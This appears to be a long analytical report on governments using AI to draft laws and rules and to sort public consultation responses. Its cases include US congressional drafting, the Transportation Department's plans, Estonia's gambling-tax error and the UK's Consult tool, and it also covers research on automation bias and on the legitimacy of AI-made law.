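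The questions may take longer too. Engadget reports that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply, so the aide may not know why the bill contains a deduction. She has still saved a day's work, and the extra work falls to the lawyer. Aides therefore have little reason to stop drafting with AI, even if Congress as a whole loses time.

The office has grown, but its lawyers' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025. Burke also described a "training bottleneck", because the experts in each field both draft its bills and train the newcomers. If they spend time repairing chatbot text, they have less time to train the people who could help them.

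To save time, the office created a "formatting only" track, which lets clients ask the lawyers to lay out existing text without any legal review. This is reasonable for a bill that a member introduces mainly to make a point. But an AI-drafted ramp bill with the wrong word in it could emerge from this track looking as if a lawyer had approved it. Most bills never become law, which limits the damage. Amendments to a bill that is sure to pass are more worrying. Few members could have spotted one wrong definition in Burke's example, the 2025 defence authorisation bill. It left committee with 1,008 pages, members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the final House version had 1,484 pages.

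Better tools would help with some of this. The House's Comparative Print Suite uses AI to show staff how a bill would change current law, and returns an error if it can't determine where a change belongs. Engadget presents it as part of the response to AI-drafted bills, but it was already on the House's list in December 2023. TaxProf Blog suggests using chatbots differently, in a back-and-forth over policy and text. An aide could tell the model to generate every question Hussey would have asked, and to draft nothing until she had answered them. She would then bring the drafting office her decisions, which are more useful to the lawyer than forty pages of text.

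### The Transportation Department's "good enough" rules

Senior leaders at the US Department of Transportation pressed staff to draft with AI. In December 2025, a presenter told staff that the department's version of Gemini, Google's AI model, could write a proposed rule in minutes or even seconds, according to two attendees who spoke to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation. One recalled the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble "word salad" (ProPublica's report, republished in the science magazine Undark, 2026).

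ProPublica also obtained notes of a January meeting at which Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". He said he wanted rules that were "good enough", rather than perfect or even very good, and added, "We're flooding the zone." He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Ascher (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that officials apparently thought AI could do "80% to 90%" of the writing.

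"Good enough" is a fair standard for a rule that updates the address to which airlines send a form, but a poor one for the department's safety rules, where a loose definition could leave some pipelines without inspections. The preamble shouldn't be treated as filler either, because a court reads it when someone challenges the rule. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a judge can strike down a rule if the agency hasn't followed the required procedures.

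In the demonstration, Gemini's output often lacked content that the law requires in the Code of Federal Regulations, according to Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026). Staff can fix such omissions with a template, but a preamble full of reasons that no official considered is harder to fix, as with SweetREX's drafts.

Publishing many proposed rules at once also makes it harder for people outside the department to object. Suppose a pipeline-safety group has two lawyers who can study four proposed rules a month. If the department publishes twelve in a month, the group has to ignore eight, and the department may not hear about any problems with them.

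It isn't clear how far the plan has gone. In April 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* still said the department was "reportedly" planning it. The article also notes that the Treasury has reported its own tool, which identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents.

### The missing words in Estonia's gambling tax

In December 2025 Estonia's parliament, the Riigikogu, voted to lower the tax on remote gambling in steps from 6% to 4% by 2029. But for 2026 the new text taxed only "skill games", according to *Finance minister, Eesti 200 MP blame officials for online casino tax mixup*, a report by the public broadcaster ERR. The text left out games of chance, which are most of what an online casino offers. Focus Gaming News' *Estonia to fix accidental elimination of gambling tax* adds that the provisions for later years included them.

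At the 5.5% rate planned for 2026, a roulette site with a taxable amount of €1 million a month should have owed €55,000 a month. Under the faulty text it owed nothing, while a skill-game site with the same taxable amount still owed €55,000.

Nobody had wanted this, and some operators even offered to keep paying, but the Finance Ministry said that voluntary payments couldn't legally count as tax. The casinos owed nothing until parliament corrected the text in February. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts the loss at some €2 million a month, which fits a forecast of about €27 million for the year. ERR later reported that the state could have earned almost €2 million had the law been right, and that eight of the country's 41 remote operators had donated about €497,000 instead. SBC News (2026) reported that in August 2026 the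 prime minister, Kristen Michal, was still promising to find the rest of the money for culture, which the tax helps to fund.

People made and approved this mistake. SBC News' *Estonia adviser who was axed after Gambling Tax Act misstep to appeal* (2026) reports that parliament's administrative office, the Chancellery, dismissed an adviser over the affair, though it said the error was not the only reason, and that she planned to appeal. Comparisons between AI and human drafts should take into account that human drafts also contain errors.

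### Whether the AI tool came before the vote

Stokel-Walker writes that a member of the public had "vibe-coded" an AI mistake finder, meaning that they described the program to an AI system that wrote the code. Stokel-Walker doesn't say when the citizen ran the tool. It flagged issues in "draft legislation", which suggests that it found the fault while parliament could still have prevented the loss, but other evidence suggests that the fault was found after the act passed. Parliament passed the act in December. Someone noticed the error in January, and the Chancellery learned of it a week later from an article by ERR, according to SBC News (2026). The first reports credited Aivar Kokk, an opposition member of the finance committee, with telling ERR and didn't mention a tool.

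The tool therefore probably found the fault after enactment, which makes this case a weaker test. A user who already suspects a clause can use the software to check it and ignore the other warnings, while a clerk checking a bill before a vote has to review them all.

An earlier warning might not have been enough either. SoloAzar's *Estonia Faces Revenue Loss After Tax Law Error Leaves Online Casinos Untaxed* (2026) reports that, according to Kokk, the issue had already come up in committee. If he is right, the bill passed even though someone had raised the problem. A parliament that adopts a checker also needs to specify who must read its warnings and whether a bill can go to a vote while one is unanswered.

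Michal responded cautiously, telling Stokel-Walker that he had encouraged parliament to consider AI tools "to avoid possible errors" and that people needed to keep thinking critically. He didn't propose that software change the text, so this use of AI would be at the lowest level of the scale.

Even so, the checker would probably be worth the money. If parliament handles 200 bills a year, the checker raises ten false alarms on each, and a lawyer needs 15 minutes to dismiss one, dismissing them all would take 500 hours a year, much less than a lawyer's full-time job. Preventing one mistake like the gambling tax would cover the cost of that work for many years.

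Software is also well suited to finding mistakes like the Estonian one, in which the law's provisions for 2026 didn't match those for later years. The ramp bill has no such mismatch, so a checker would pass it whether the member wanted a deduction or a grant. The Italian Chamber of Deputies backs GENAI4LEX-B, a project that checks bills against drafting standards, which should also be better at finding sloppy text than wrong choices.

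### New Zealand's explanatory notes

Telling a bill's sponsor in plain words what the text would do can reveal a wrong choice. New Zealand bills come with an explanatory note that does this clause by clause and has no legal force. In 2025 the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested whether AI could write first drafts of these clause notes.

If an AI system had explained Estonia's clause as "in 2026, this tax applies only to games of skill", a member of parliament might have asked about casinos. The system would have to work from the clause alone, because if it also saw a ministry memo about taxing all remote gambling, it might describe what the ministry intended and hide the mistake.

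The trial was only a proof of concept. Stokel-Walker reports that the office linked it to concerns about data sovereignty and over-reliance. Data sovereignty means keeping control of one's data, which is hard if an unpublished bill has to pass through a foreign company's servers. Over-reliance is probably the worse problem for readers, because a busy member may read only the note, and an error in it could mislead her about a correct clause.

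### Telling legislators that AI wrote the text

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. After it became law, its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He said the council would never have voted on the proposal if he had told them earlier.

He may well have been right, and rejecting a sensible ordinance because of who or what drafted it would have been silly. The councillors could read the text and decide for themselves who should pay for a stolen meter. Whether a law is less legitimate because a machine wrote it is a separate question. But his reasoning also shows why parliaments can't rely on sponsors to disclose AI use voluntarily. Sponsors who expect to lose votes by disclosing it will keep quiet.

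Few rules require lawmakers to disclose their use of AI. McQue reports that no rule limits the use of AI in writing laws or requires a human to draft them. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, published guidelines on AI in 2024 that call for transparency and human oversight, but they are only advice. Ruth Fox, who directs the Hansard Society, a British research group on parliament, told Stokel-Walker that there should be transparency about "what will be declared when and how".

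A yes-or-no disclosure of AI use wouldn't be very informative. In June 2026 Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida posted apparent evidence that a staffer had drafted legislation with Claude. According to Gizmodo, she then seemed to confirm that the chatbot had at least edited a bill, but deleted that post and wrote instead that it had only summarised the bill. A "yes" would cover drafting, editing and summarising alike, and will probably soon apply to nearly every bill.

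A more useful declaration would go to the drafting office with the text and state which sections AI wrote, what the sponsor asked for, and who checked the citations and definitions. For the ramp bill, it might read, "AI wrote sections 2 to 4 from a request for $2,000 of tax relief. Nobody has checked them." The lawyer would then know to ask about households that owe no tax before she read the rest. An aide may not know how an outside group wrote its text, so the office would also have to ask the group, and it couldn't easily verify the answer.

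## Public consultation read and summarised by AI

Governments often ask for the public's views on a proposed rule before they adopt it, and some now use AI to read the answers. These consultations let people who live under a rule report effects that officials haven't measured. The UK government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, a team that builds software for departments, developed a tool called Consult to sort the responses. Consult doesn't draft laws or make decisions, so it ranks low on the scale. But a busy minister may learn what the public said only through Consult's categories.

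### How Consult sorts responses

Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes three steps, which staff repeat for each question in a consultation.

1. Find themes. The software groups all the responses by topic and produces a long list of themes, such as "cost to small firms".
2. Approve themes. The policy team adds, edits or removes themes.
3. Assign responses. An LLM compares each response with the approved list and gives it one or more themes.

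Officials then get a dashboard that shows how often each theme came up and lets them open the original text.

Before Consult, a team of people read a sample of responses to draw up a list of themes, then read all the responses and counted how many raised each theme. Departments often pay consultants to do this, and *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, an archived government page, says it can cost up to £100,000 and take several months per consultation. Consult has one clear advantage over this method because it looks for themes in all the responses rather than just a sample.

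The policy team's approval is a real check, but the team may also have written the proposal. If the team merges "this will close my shop" into "effects on business", the dashboard no longer shows the strongest objection separately.

### The water review

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which the government had set up to review water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult to sort responses to its call for evidence. The UK government, which built Consult, reports in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts spent 22 hours checking the results.

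The experts' 22 hours come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample. Their time also cost more than the computing. The government values 75,000 days of manual analysis at £20 million, or £267 a day. At that rate, their checking would have cost about £800. The total is still far less than a consultant would charge.

Of the 50,000 responses, 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns run by groups such as 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage, according to the Independent Water Commission's summary (2025). The rest comprised 1,605 responses through the online form, 162 by email and two by post. The Commission merged campaign answers with the rest where the questions matched. It handled one campaign of 970 responses separately because all of those responses followed a single template.

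Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities one by one. That is a sensible use of their time, but it means a human is more likely to read a submission from an organisation with a policy department than one from an individual who fills in the web form.

### How closely Consult matched human readers

The Incubator's fullest published test used a 2025 consultation on disability benefits by the Department for Work and Pensions, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. For each answer, the Incubator treated the reviewer's themes as correct and combined Consult's precision and recall into an F1 score:

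F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If Consult assigns theme A and the reviewer chooses A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. The Incubator averaged these scores over all the answers.

| Comparison | Answers | Identical themes | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consult and one reviewer | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Two reviewers | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |

The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. But the reviewers saw Consult's themes beside each answer and changed the ones they disagreed with, taking a median of 19 seconds. Suppose two reviewers each change 20 answers in 100, picked at random. Each of them matches Consult on 80, but they match each other on only about 64, the ones that neither changed. Consult would therefore agree with the reviewers more than they agree with each other even if their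 changes were random. Automation bias would raise its score further. A fairer test would have people choose themes before they see the tool's.

The head start doesn't always produce a good score. The Incubator ran a separate test on answers from a campaign website. In the first round, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against the two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a second round, with one reviewer per answer, Consult scored 0.86. Because the score can double between rounds, it depends on much more than how well the tool reads. Experts may have improved the list of themes in between, as they did for the main responses.

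The government's headline comparison for the water review also needs careful reading. Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time, but Consult had two chances to match and each group had only one. If agreement means identical themes, a third human group that matched each of the others 55% of the time would match at least one of them between 55% and 77.5% of the time. Consult's 83% is still higher, but possibly by only about five points.

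The Incubator found no difference in accuracy between disabled and non-disabled respondents. A separate tool at the Department for Transport was systematically less accurate for some demographic groups, according to a December 2025 evaluation by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, reported in Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*. The evaluators had warned that LLMs may handle poor English or slang badly. The tool assigns a theme only if most of several models agree, which removes random errors but not weaknesses the models share. People also review the list of themes. This helps if a theme is missing, but not if the models put a badly spelt letter under the wrong one.

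### One letter among thousands

Suppose a city asks whether its shops should stop filing their yearly report on flammable goods, and gets 3,000 responses. Shopkeepers send 2,880 copies of a form letter saying that the report wastes their time, and 119 residents write that they worry about fires. One insurance broker writes that many small shops' fire insurance is valid only if the shop has the city's receipt for the report. Ending the reporting requirement would therefore cancel the insurance of some of the shopkeepers who sent the form letter.

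| Theme | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on shops | 2,881 | 96% |
| Fire safety | 119 | 4% |

The tool put the broker's letter under a reasonable heading, but there it looks like just one more response in favour of repeal. If the tool had misread the letter completely, its average F1 score would have fallen by at most 0.0003.

The published tests would probably not reveal such a loss. The Incubator checked whether reviewers' corrections changed the ranking of themes, and found that themes moved by half a place on average. It left out themes with under 5% of the responses, reasoning that they matter less to the overall picture. This is reasonable for describing what most people said, but the broker's letter matters because of its point about insurance, however few people noticed it.

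Reviewers marked 4.5% of the benefit answers "None of the above", meaning they made a point missing from the list. The Incubator takes this as reassurance that the list had no large gaps, though the share amounts to about 3,200 answers. Consult couldn't choose that option itself. If it could, a person would need about 17 hours to read every answer it put there, at the reviewers' usual pace.

That wouldn't help the broker, whose letter does fit a theme. It would take less work to have ordinary software set aside exact copies of the form letter. An official could then read the remaining 120 responses, including the broker's, in well under two hours. SweetREX's grouping of comments has the same risk, and the same precaution would help there.

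Some consultation tools let participants correct the AI's reading of what they said. Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026) describes Dembrane, which transcribes small-group conversations, identifies themes and shows the analysis to participants while they are still in the room. A city could do something similar by email. The broker would see her letter classed as "effects on shops" and could reply that her point was about insurance. This would meet two standards in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, which says people should be able to trace a summary back to the evidence and contest it.

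### A summary with the disagreement removed

The loss can also happen after sorting, when someone turns the themes into prose. Canada's government received 64,600 responses to a 30-day consultation on AI policy in October 2025 and used four language models to find common themes. It also used AI to analyse 32 papers from its expert committee. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the official summary with the papers and found that the experts had described slow procurement and late funding decisions as part of Canada's problem, while the summary presented their advice as balanced priorities with few trade-offs.

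Geist, a Canadian law professor, used two AI summaries of his own to make his comparison, so it isn't a clean test of AI against human reading. It also doesn't show whether a model or an official softened the text. Anyone can check his claim because the government had published the experts' papers, but nobody outside government can check the summary against the 64,600 survey responses, which it had not published.

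Running the software again is a poor substitute for that check. In CU Anschutz's *AI-Assisted Thematic Analysis in a Quality Improvement Evaluation* (2026), a medical researcher reports that she could replicate the findings of an AI analysis of interviews, but that they contained subtle misrepresentations.

### Fake respondents and AI-written objections

In autumn 2023 the UK government consulted on tobacco and vaping and received 118,756 responses. It judged that automated programs had sent 90,835 of them. According to the government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), these responses didn't fit the path a person takes through the online form. Many were duplicates, sent at high frequency from a small number of internet addresses. Officials excluded them and analysed the other 27,921.

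IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses In Failed Bid* describes a 2026 study of a UK tobacco and vape consultation by researchers at Edinburgh and Bath. All but two of the fake responses chose the same answer, against restrictions on disposable vapes. Of the valid responses, 79.6% supported restrictions, but if officials had counted every response, support would have appeared to be roughly 19%. Tobacco Reporter's *Study Says AI Bots Flooded UK Tobacco and Vape Consultation* (2026) reports that the researchers couldn't establish who organised the campaign.

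Both outlets call the senders AI bots, but the government's document mentions only automated programs, and a simple script could have sent so many duplicates. The case therefore shows how mass fakes can affect a count, but not how well officials would cope with fakes written by an LLM. An LLM can write a different letter for each invented respondent, with different details about their shop or children and different spelling mistakes. Removing exact copies would then not help, and the insurance broker's letter would be one of 3,000 different letters. Officials could still look for unusual traffic, at least until the sender spread it over more addresses.

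AI also helps real people to object. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that people can already use an AI tool to object to UK planning applications. Suppose a woman's neighbour wants to build an extension that will darken her kitchen. Such a tool could turn her genuine complaint into a letter about the council's rules on daylight that she might otherwise have needed a consultant to write. It could as easily add six objections she had never thought of. A planning officer would have to check them all, and could no longer judge how much she cares from the length of her letter.

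Coordinating responses to a consultation isn't fraud. The Critic, a British magazine, cites a 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance that received 473,461 responses, 99.9% of them through copy-and-paste forms from campaign groups. It argues that consumers who shared a link to an EU consultation on nicotine taxes were no more "bots" than those groups' supporters. That seems right about people who knew what they were sending, but officials may not know who organised the responses. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of the individual responses to a vaping consultation contained text from an industry campaign's template. The individuals didn't have to declare the industry's interest.

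### Identity checks, limits and random panels

Identity checks would have stopped most of the fake vape responses, since the senders would have needed 90,835 real identities. But such checks also deter real people, as IBTimes UK notes. Someone who lives on disability benefits may not want to criticise a cut under her own name to the department that pays her. An independent body could check identities and pass on only the text of the responses, though she would have to trust that body.

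Schmitz suggests getting "every citizen to say one thing". This would stop one person from sending a hundred letters, but only with some kind of identity check, because otherwise someone could use a program to pose as a hundred citizens. It also wouldn't limit campaigns. If each of the 48,345 campaign responses on water came from a different person, the rule would remove none of them.

Officials could make it less rewarding to flood a consultation by not treating responses as votes. If the department announced in advance that it would treat 90,000 copies of one argument as one argument, nobody would gain by sending duplicates. But ministers like to quote percentages, which gives people a reason to send duplicates anyway. Officials would also still need time to check a flood of different, plausible factual claims.

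Even an accurate count of responses doesn't measure public opinion, because people choose whether to respond. After officials had removed fake responses from the vape consultation, people aged 75 or over made up 2.4% of individual respondents but 8.7% of the population. A random sample of citizens is much less prone to this bias. The organisers decide whom to invite, which keeps bots out, and they can balance the panel by age and region. With 1,000 people, the usual margin of error is about three percentage points. People who decline the invitation may still differ from those who accept.

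A panel is bad at finding rare knowledge, however. If one adult in 10,000 knows about the clause in the fire policies, a panel of 100 has about a 1% chance of including anyone who does. The open call can find the insurance broker, but only the panel can measure support. A government could use the open call to collect reports of harms and reasons, have people check the serious ones, and then ask a panel to weigh them.

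### The Habermas Machine

A panel also has to turn its members' opinions into something a legislature can use. In 2024 Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published an experiment in which an AI system did this. They named the system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how people reach understanding through discussion. In the study, 5,734 people in Britain gave their opinions on contested political questions, mostly in small groups.

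Each participant first wrote an opinion. An LLM used the opinions to write several candidate statements for the group. A second model, called a reward model, predicted how much each participant would endorse each candidate, and the system combined the predicted rankings to choose the best ones. Participants rated these and wrote criticisms of the leading statement. The first model then used the criticisms to write new versions, and the group chose again.

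The researchers also had human mediators write statements for comparison. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI's. That is a modest lead, but software can serve thousands of groups at once. The AI's statements also incorporated dissenting views instead of simply repeating the majority's. Participants' views tended to converge, and a virtual citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the UK population gave similar results.

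Newer models would probably write better statements than those of 2024, but they wouldn't supply facts that participants lack. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), a paper on how far decisions about AI can be democratic, points out that the machine doesn't inform participants and only looks for common ground among people who are already informed. Five people could all endorse ending the flammable-goods report without any of them knowing about the insurance. Citizens' panels usually hear from experts first, and a panel that used the machine would need to do the same.

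Later work has tried to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This removes the limit on how many people can take part but adds a new source of error, because a representative can only argue from what its owner has told it. The broker's representative would need to know about the receipt, which she might never think to mention.

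### Agreed wording and decisions about law

Several critics object to the aim itself. Volpe (2025), discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be designed to end in consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the choice of what to optimise, the training data and the method of combining opinions each reflect a view of what deliberation is for.

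An invented example shows why this matters for law. Five people are discussing the flammable-goods report, and the reward model predicts which of them would endorse each of three statements.

| Candidate statement | Predicted to endorse it | What the city council learns |
|---|---|---|
| Shops should stop filing the report | 3 of 5 | The group leans towards repeal |
| Only shops that store more than 50 litres should file | 4 of 5 | A rule that it could draft |
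| The city should prevent fires without wasting shopkeepers' time | 5 of 5 | Almost nothing |

If statements are judged only by endorsement, the one that says the least wins. The round of criticism helps somewhat, because a participant can object that the statement avoids the question. But she has to notice that it does, and the other participants may prefer to finish rather than revise it.

Tessler and colleagues partly accept this point in *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026). They say that common ground can include a clear description of a disagreement, such as "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which then goes to a vote or a negotiation. Other methods don't produce a single statement. Pol.is, an online discussion tool, uses voting and clustering to map where people disagree, and Fish and colleagues (2025) worked out how to choose a set of statements that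 represents opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. Both would be more useful to a council than a statement that everyone supports preventing fires, although they would still probably miss a view held by only one person.

Participants who endorse a statement have agreed to its wording, but they may expect different things from it. A shopkeeper who stores 40 litres might endorse the 50-litre rule expecting to save two hours a year, while a resident might endorse it thinking the fire service will inspect everyone else. The council has to settle what the group left open, including who inspects, what the fine is and what happens to the insurance. It can also be voted out if a shop with 49 litres burns down, while the participants can't. Players in the machine-designed redistribution game voted after they had lived under the rules, so they knew what they were choosing, but the five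 participants here have only read a sentence.

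## Does human approval keep authority with humans?

The UAE promises that humans will decide at every critical point in its system, and according to HUD's slides, staff control every decision. In a 2022 review, Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies that rely on this kind of human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies require, and that the policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look safe. Later experiments support part of his conclusion, but the results depend heavily on who does the checking and what they have to judge.

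### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps, a US benefit for poor households. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. One group saw only the questions, while the others also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance so they could control how many were right.

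| Share of suggestions that were right | Caseworkers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

The suggestions helped on average, but caseworkers with a good chatbot scored well below the chatbot itself because they rejected many correct suggestions. On hard questions, even those who saw only correct suggestions got just 65% right. On easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two thirds. If, hypothetically, 75 in 100 caseworkers would answer an easy question correctly on their own, a wrong suggestion would lead 50 of those 75 to get it wrong.

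Reviewers approve some faulty drafts and reject some good ones, so the number they reject is a poor measure of how well they review. Suppose software drafts 100 amendments, of which 10 are faulty, and two offices each reject 10. One office rejects exactly the faulty drafts, while the other chooses 10 at random, so on average it rejects one faulty draft and nine good ones, and approves the other nine faulty ones. Both offices have a 10% rejection rate. A government could tell them apart by adding a few drafts with deliberate errors and counting how many each office catches.

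The caseworkers had to answer without looking anything up, whereas someone reviewing a draft law can open the statute. On the other hand, 37% of the caseworkers failed an attention check. The researchers kept their answers in the main results, reasoning that caseworkers also have competing demands on their attention at work, and the same is true of ministers.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, two scholars of public administration, had earlier found no automation bias: people were no more likely to follow advice when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. In an experiment with 904 citizens, participants were more likely to follow advice that fitted a stereotype about the group concerned, whichever source they were told it came from. The researchers call this selective adherence. They didn't find it among 1,345 Dutch civil servants, who took part soon after a scandal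 over a discriminatory algorithm used to police childcare benefits.

These findings are compatible with those of Gosciak and colleagues, who compared people using a chatbot with people who had no adviser. A wrong memo from a trusted colleague might have misled the caseworkers as badly. For legal work, selective adherence may be the bigger danger, because officials often have firm views about regulation. A reviewer who thinks most rules are unnecessary will probably check a recommendation to repeal a rule less carefully than a recommendation to keep it.

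*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that cadets at West Point, the US military academy, were less prone to automation bias than a similar sample of the public. The paper suggests that training in decision-making and AI can lower the risk. That's plausible, but the academy selects its cadets, so they may have differed from the public before any training.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, which may explain much of the disagreement. A government can change all three. The OECD's *Future directions for BPA*, on behavioural research in public administration, names automation bias and selective adherence as risks for civil servants and calls for more research into the safe use of AI.

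Better software may also make reviewing harder. If one draft in five is faulty, a reviewer who reads ten a day will find about two faults a day and stay alert. If one in 200 is faulty, she will come across about one a month, and may have stopped looking by then. *Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of people judging answers from an AI system they know is usually right, and describes giving them meaningful help as a non-trivial problem.

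### Opinions that shift during writing

Officials who write with a model may adopt the views its suggestions favor before there is a finished draft to approve. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant whose suggestions favored one side. Those who used the assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph supporting that side as those who wrote without it, and more likely to say afterwards that they held that view. Cornell University's account of the work appears in AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

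A larger study followed in March 2026. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues while an AI assistant offered biased completions of their sentences. The attitudes they reported afterwards moved towards the positions the completions favoured. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand did not reduce the shift, nor did telling others about it afterwards.

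Human approval assumes that reviewers would notice such an influence. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) interviewed 19 people about writing with AI and analysed 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them had become a central part of the work, and took time away from coming up with ideas. The writers didn't notice the AI's influence, and felt fully in control because they could, in principle, edit the final text. An official who signs an AI-drafted amendment is in the same position. She can change any word, but she may mainly edit the AI's wording and never think of the amendment she would have written herself.

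Pointing out the changes may not be enough either. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI, and 11,091 others read them without knowing which were which. Writers came across as more opinionated and more competent when they used AI. The writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text, even once they knew about them. When the researchers steered the AI away from the distortions that people objected to, its text was accepted less. A supplier that judges its drafting tool by how often officials accept the text would therefore have a reason to leave the distortions in.

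None of these studies tested legislators. A member of parliament probably has a settled view on the death penalty, and voters who expect her to keep it. But most legislation covers details such as how many litres of solvent a shop may store before it has to file a report. She is unlikely to have an opinion on that when she starts reading, so she may take her first one from the model.

### Avery's "hard problem"

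Joseph Avery, a legal scholar at the University of Miami, raises a concern that better reviewing would not resolve. In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Avery, 2026), he asks whether law that AI has written or substantially shaped can be as legitimate as law made by people, even if the AI reasons perfectly. He calls this the "hard" problem, a term he borrows from the philosopher David Chalmers, who distinguished the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of why there is any experience at all. Avery considers bias, accuracy and transparency easy problems because people can at least imagine what a solution would look like.

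1. A law's authority rests partly on the human practices behind it, such as arguing in public and giving reasons, and not only on its content and the correct procedure.
2. Only persons can take part in those practices, because they call for someone who can listen, accept a reason as her own and take the blame.
3. When AI writes a law or substantially shapes it, persons do less of this.
4. So the law may lack some of the authority of an identical law made by people, and making the AI more accurate or transparent won't restore it.

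Avery contrasts law with surgery, where a patient who comes out healthy has no reason to care whether a robot performed the operation. He presents the conclusion as an open question, so he only has to show that the problem is real.

Avery's main evidence for the first premise is a set of experiments. Participants read about a court ruling on the use of a public park. In one version the court relied on its own deliberation, in another it used AI for research, and in a third AI did the research and wrote the opinion, which the court merely approved. The ruling's text was the same each time. Participants gave it the least moral authority when AI had written it. They also gave it somewhat less when AI had only done the research than when the court had relied on its own deliberation. Experiments on legislation gave similar results. Avery acknowledges that the studies are few, have modest samples,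 and rely mainly on surveys.

In the third version of the ruling, unlike the first, an AI system wrote the opinion and the judges barely engaged with the case. Participants may have objected mostly to the judges' lack of engagement. A useful comparison would be a version in which a young law clerk wrote the opinion and the court merely approved it. If the ratings fell just as far, the problem would be careless delegation, which long predates AI.

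There is also a gap between the authority people see in a law and the authority it deserves. If participants rated a law lower after learning that a woman had drafted it, their ratings wouldn't show that it had less authority. Avery tries to close the gap with a thought experiment about two identical apples, one of which nobody recognises as food. He thinks a reasonable observer might conclude that an apple isn't an apple if it prompts none of the usual responses and nothing else explains this. In the experiments, the participants' knowledge of the AI does explain their responses, which are therefore evidence of how people react to AI rather than of how much authority the law deserves.

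People are more willing to obey laws they consider legitimate. If they believe, even mistakenly, that using AI makes a law less legitimate, a government that drafts with AI might find its laws harder to enforce. The councillors in Porto Alegre may have avoided that reaction only because their colleague waited until after the vote to disclose that he had used ChatGPT.

For the second premise, Avery draws on Frank Pasquale, who argues that due process means being heard by a person who must answer in good faith. Someone contesting a fine in court wants a correct result, but she also wants someone to take in what she said and explain why it wasn't enough. Joshua Davis adds that moral judgement needs a first-person point of view, which a machine lacks. John Searle's Chinese Room illustrates the idea. A man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages perfectly by looking up symbols in a rulebook,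 without understanding his answers. Avery also presents the opposing view of Daniel Dennett, who thought that human consciousness might itself be a kind of illusion, which would make the difference between people and machines less important. Avery replies that humans at least treat reasons as their own and accept blame.

This premise works better for courts than for legislatures. A judge hears a particular person and owes her an answer, but a tax law applies to millions of people. A parliament also has no single first-person view. If 51 of 100 members vote for a bill, some may want the revenue while others are repaying a favour. Each of them can still endorse the bill and be blamed for it, whoever wrote it. The premise therefore seems to require only that people adopt the reasons for a law, not that they write its text.

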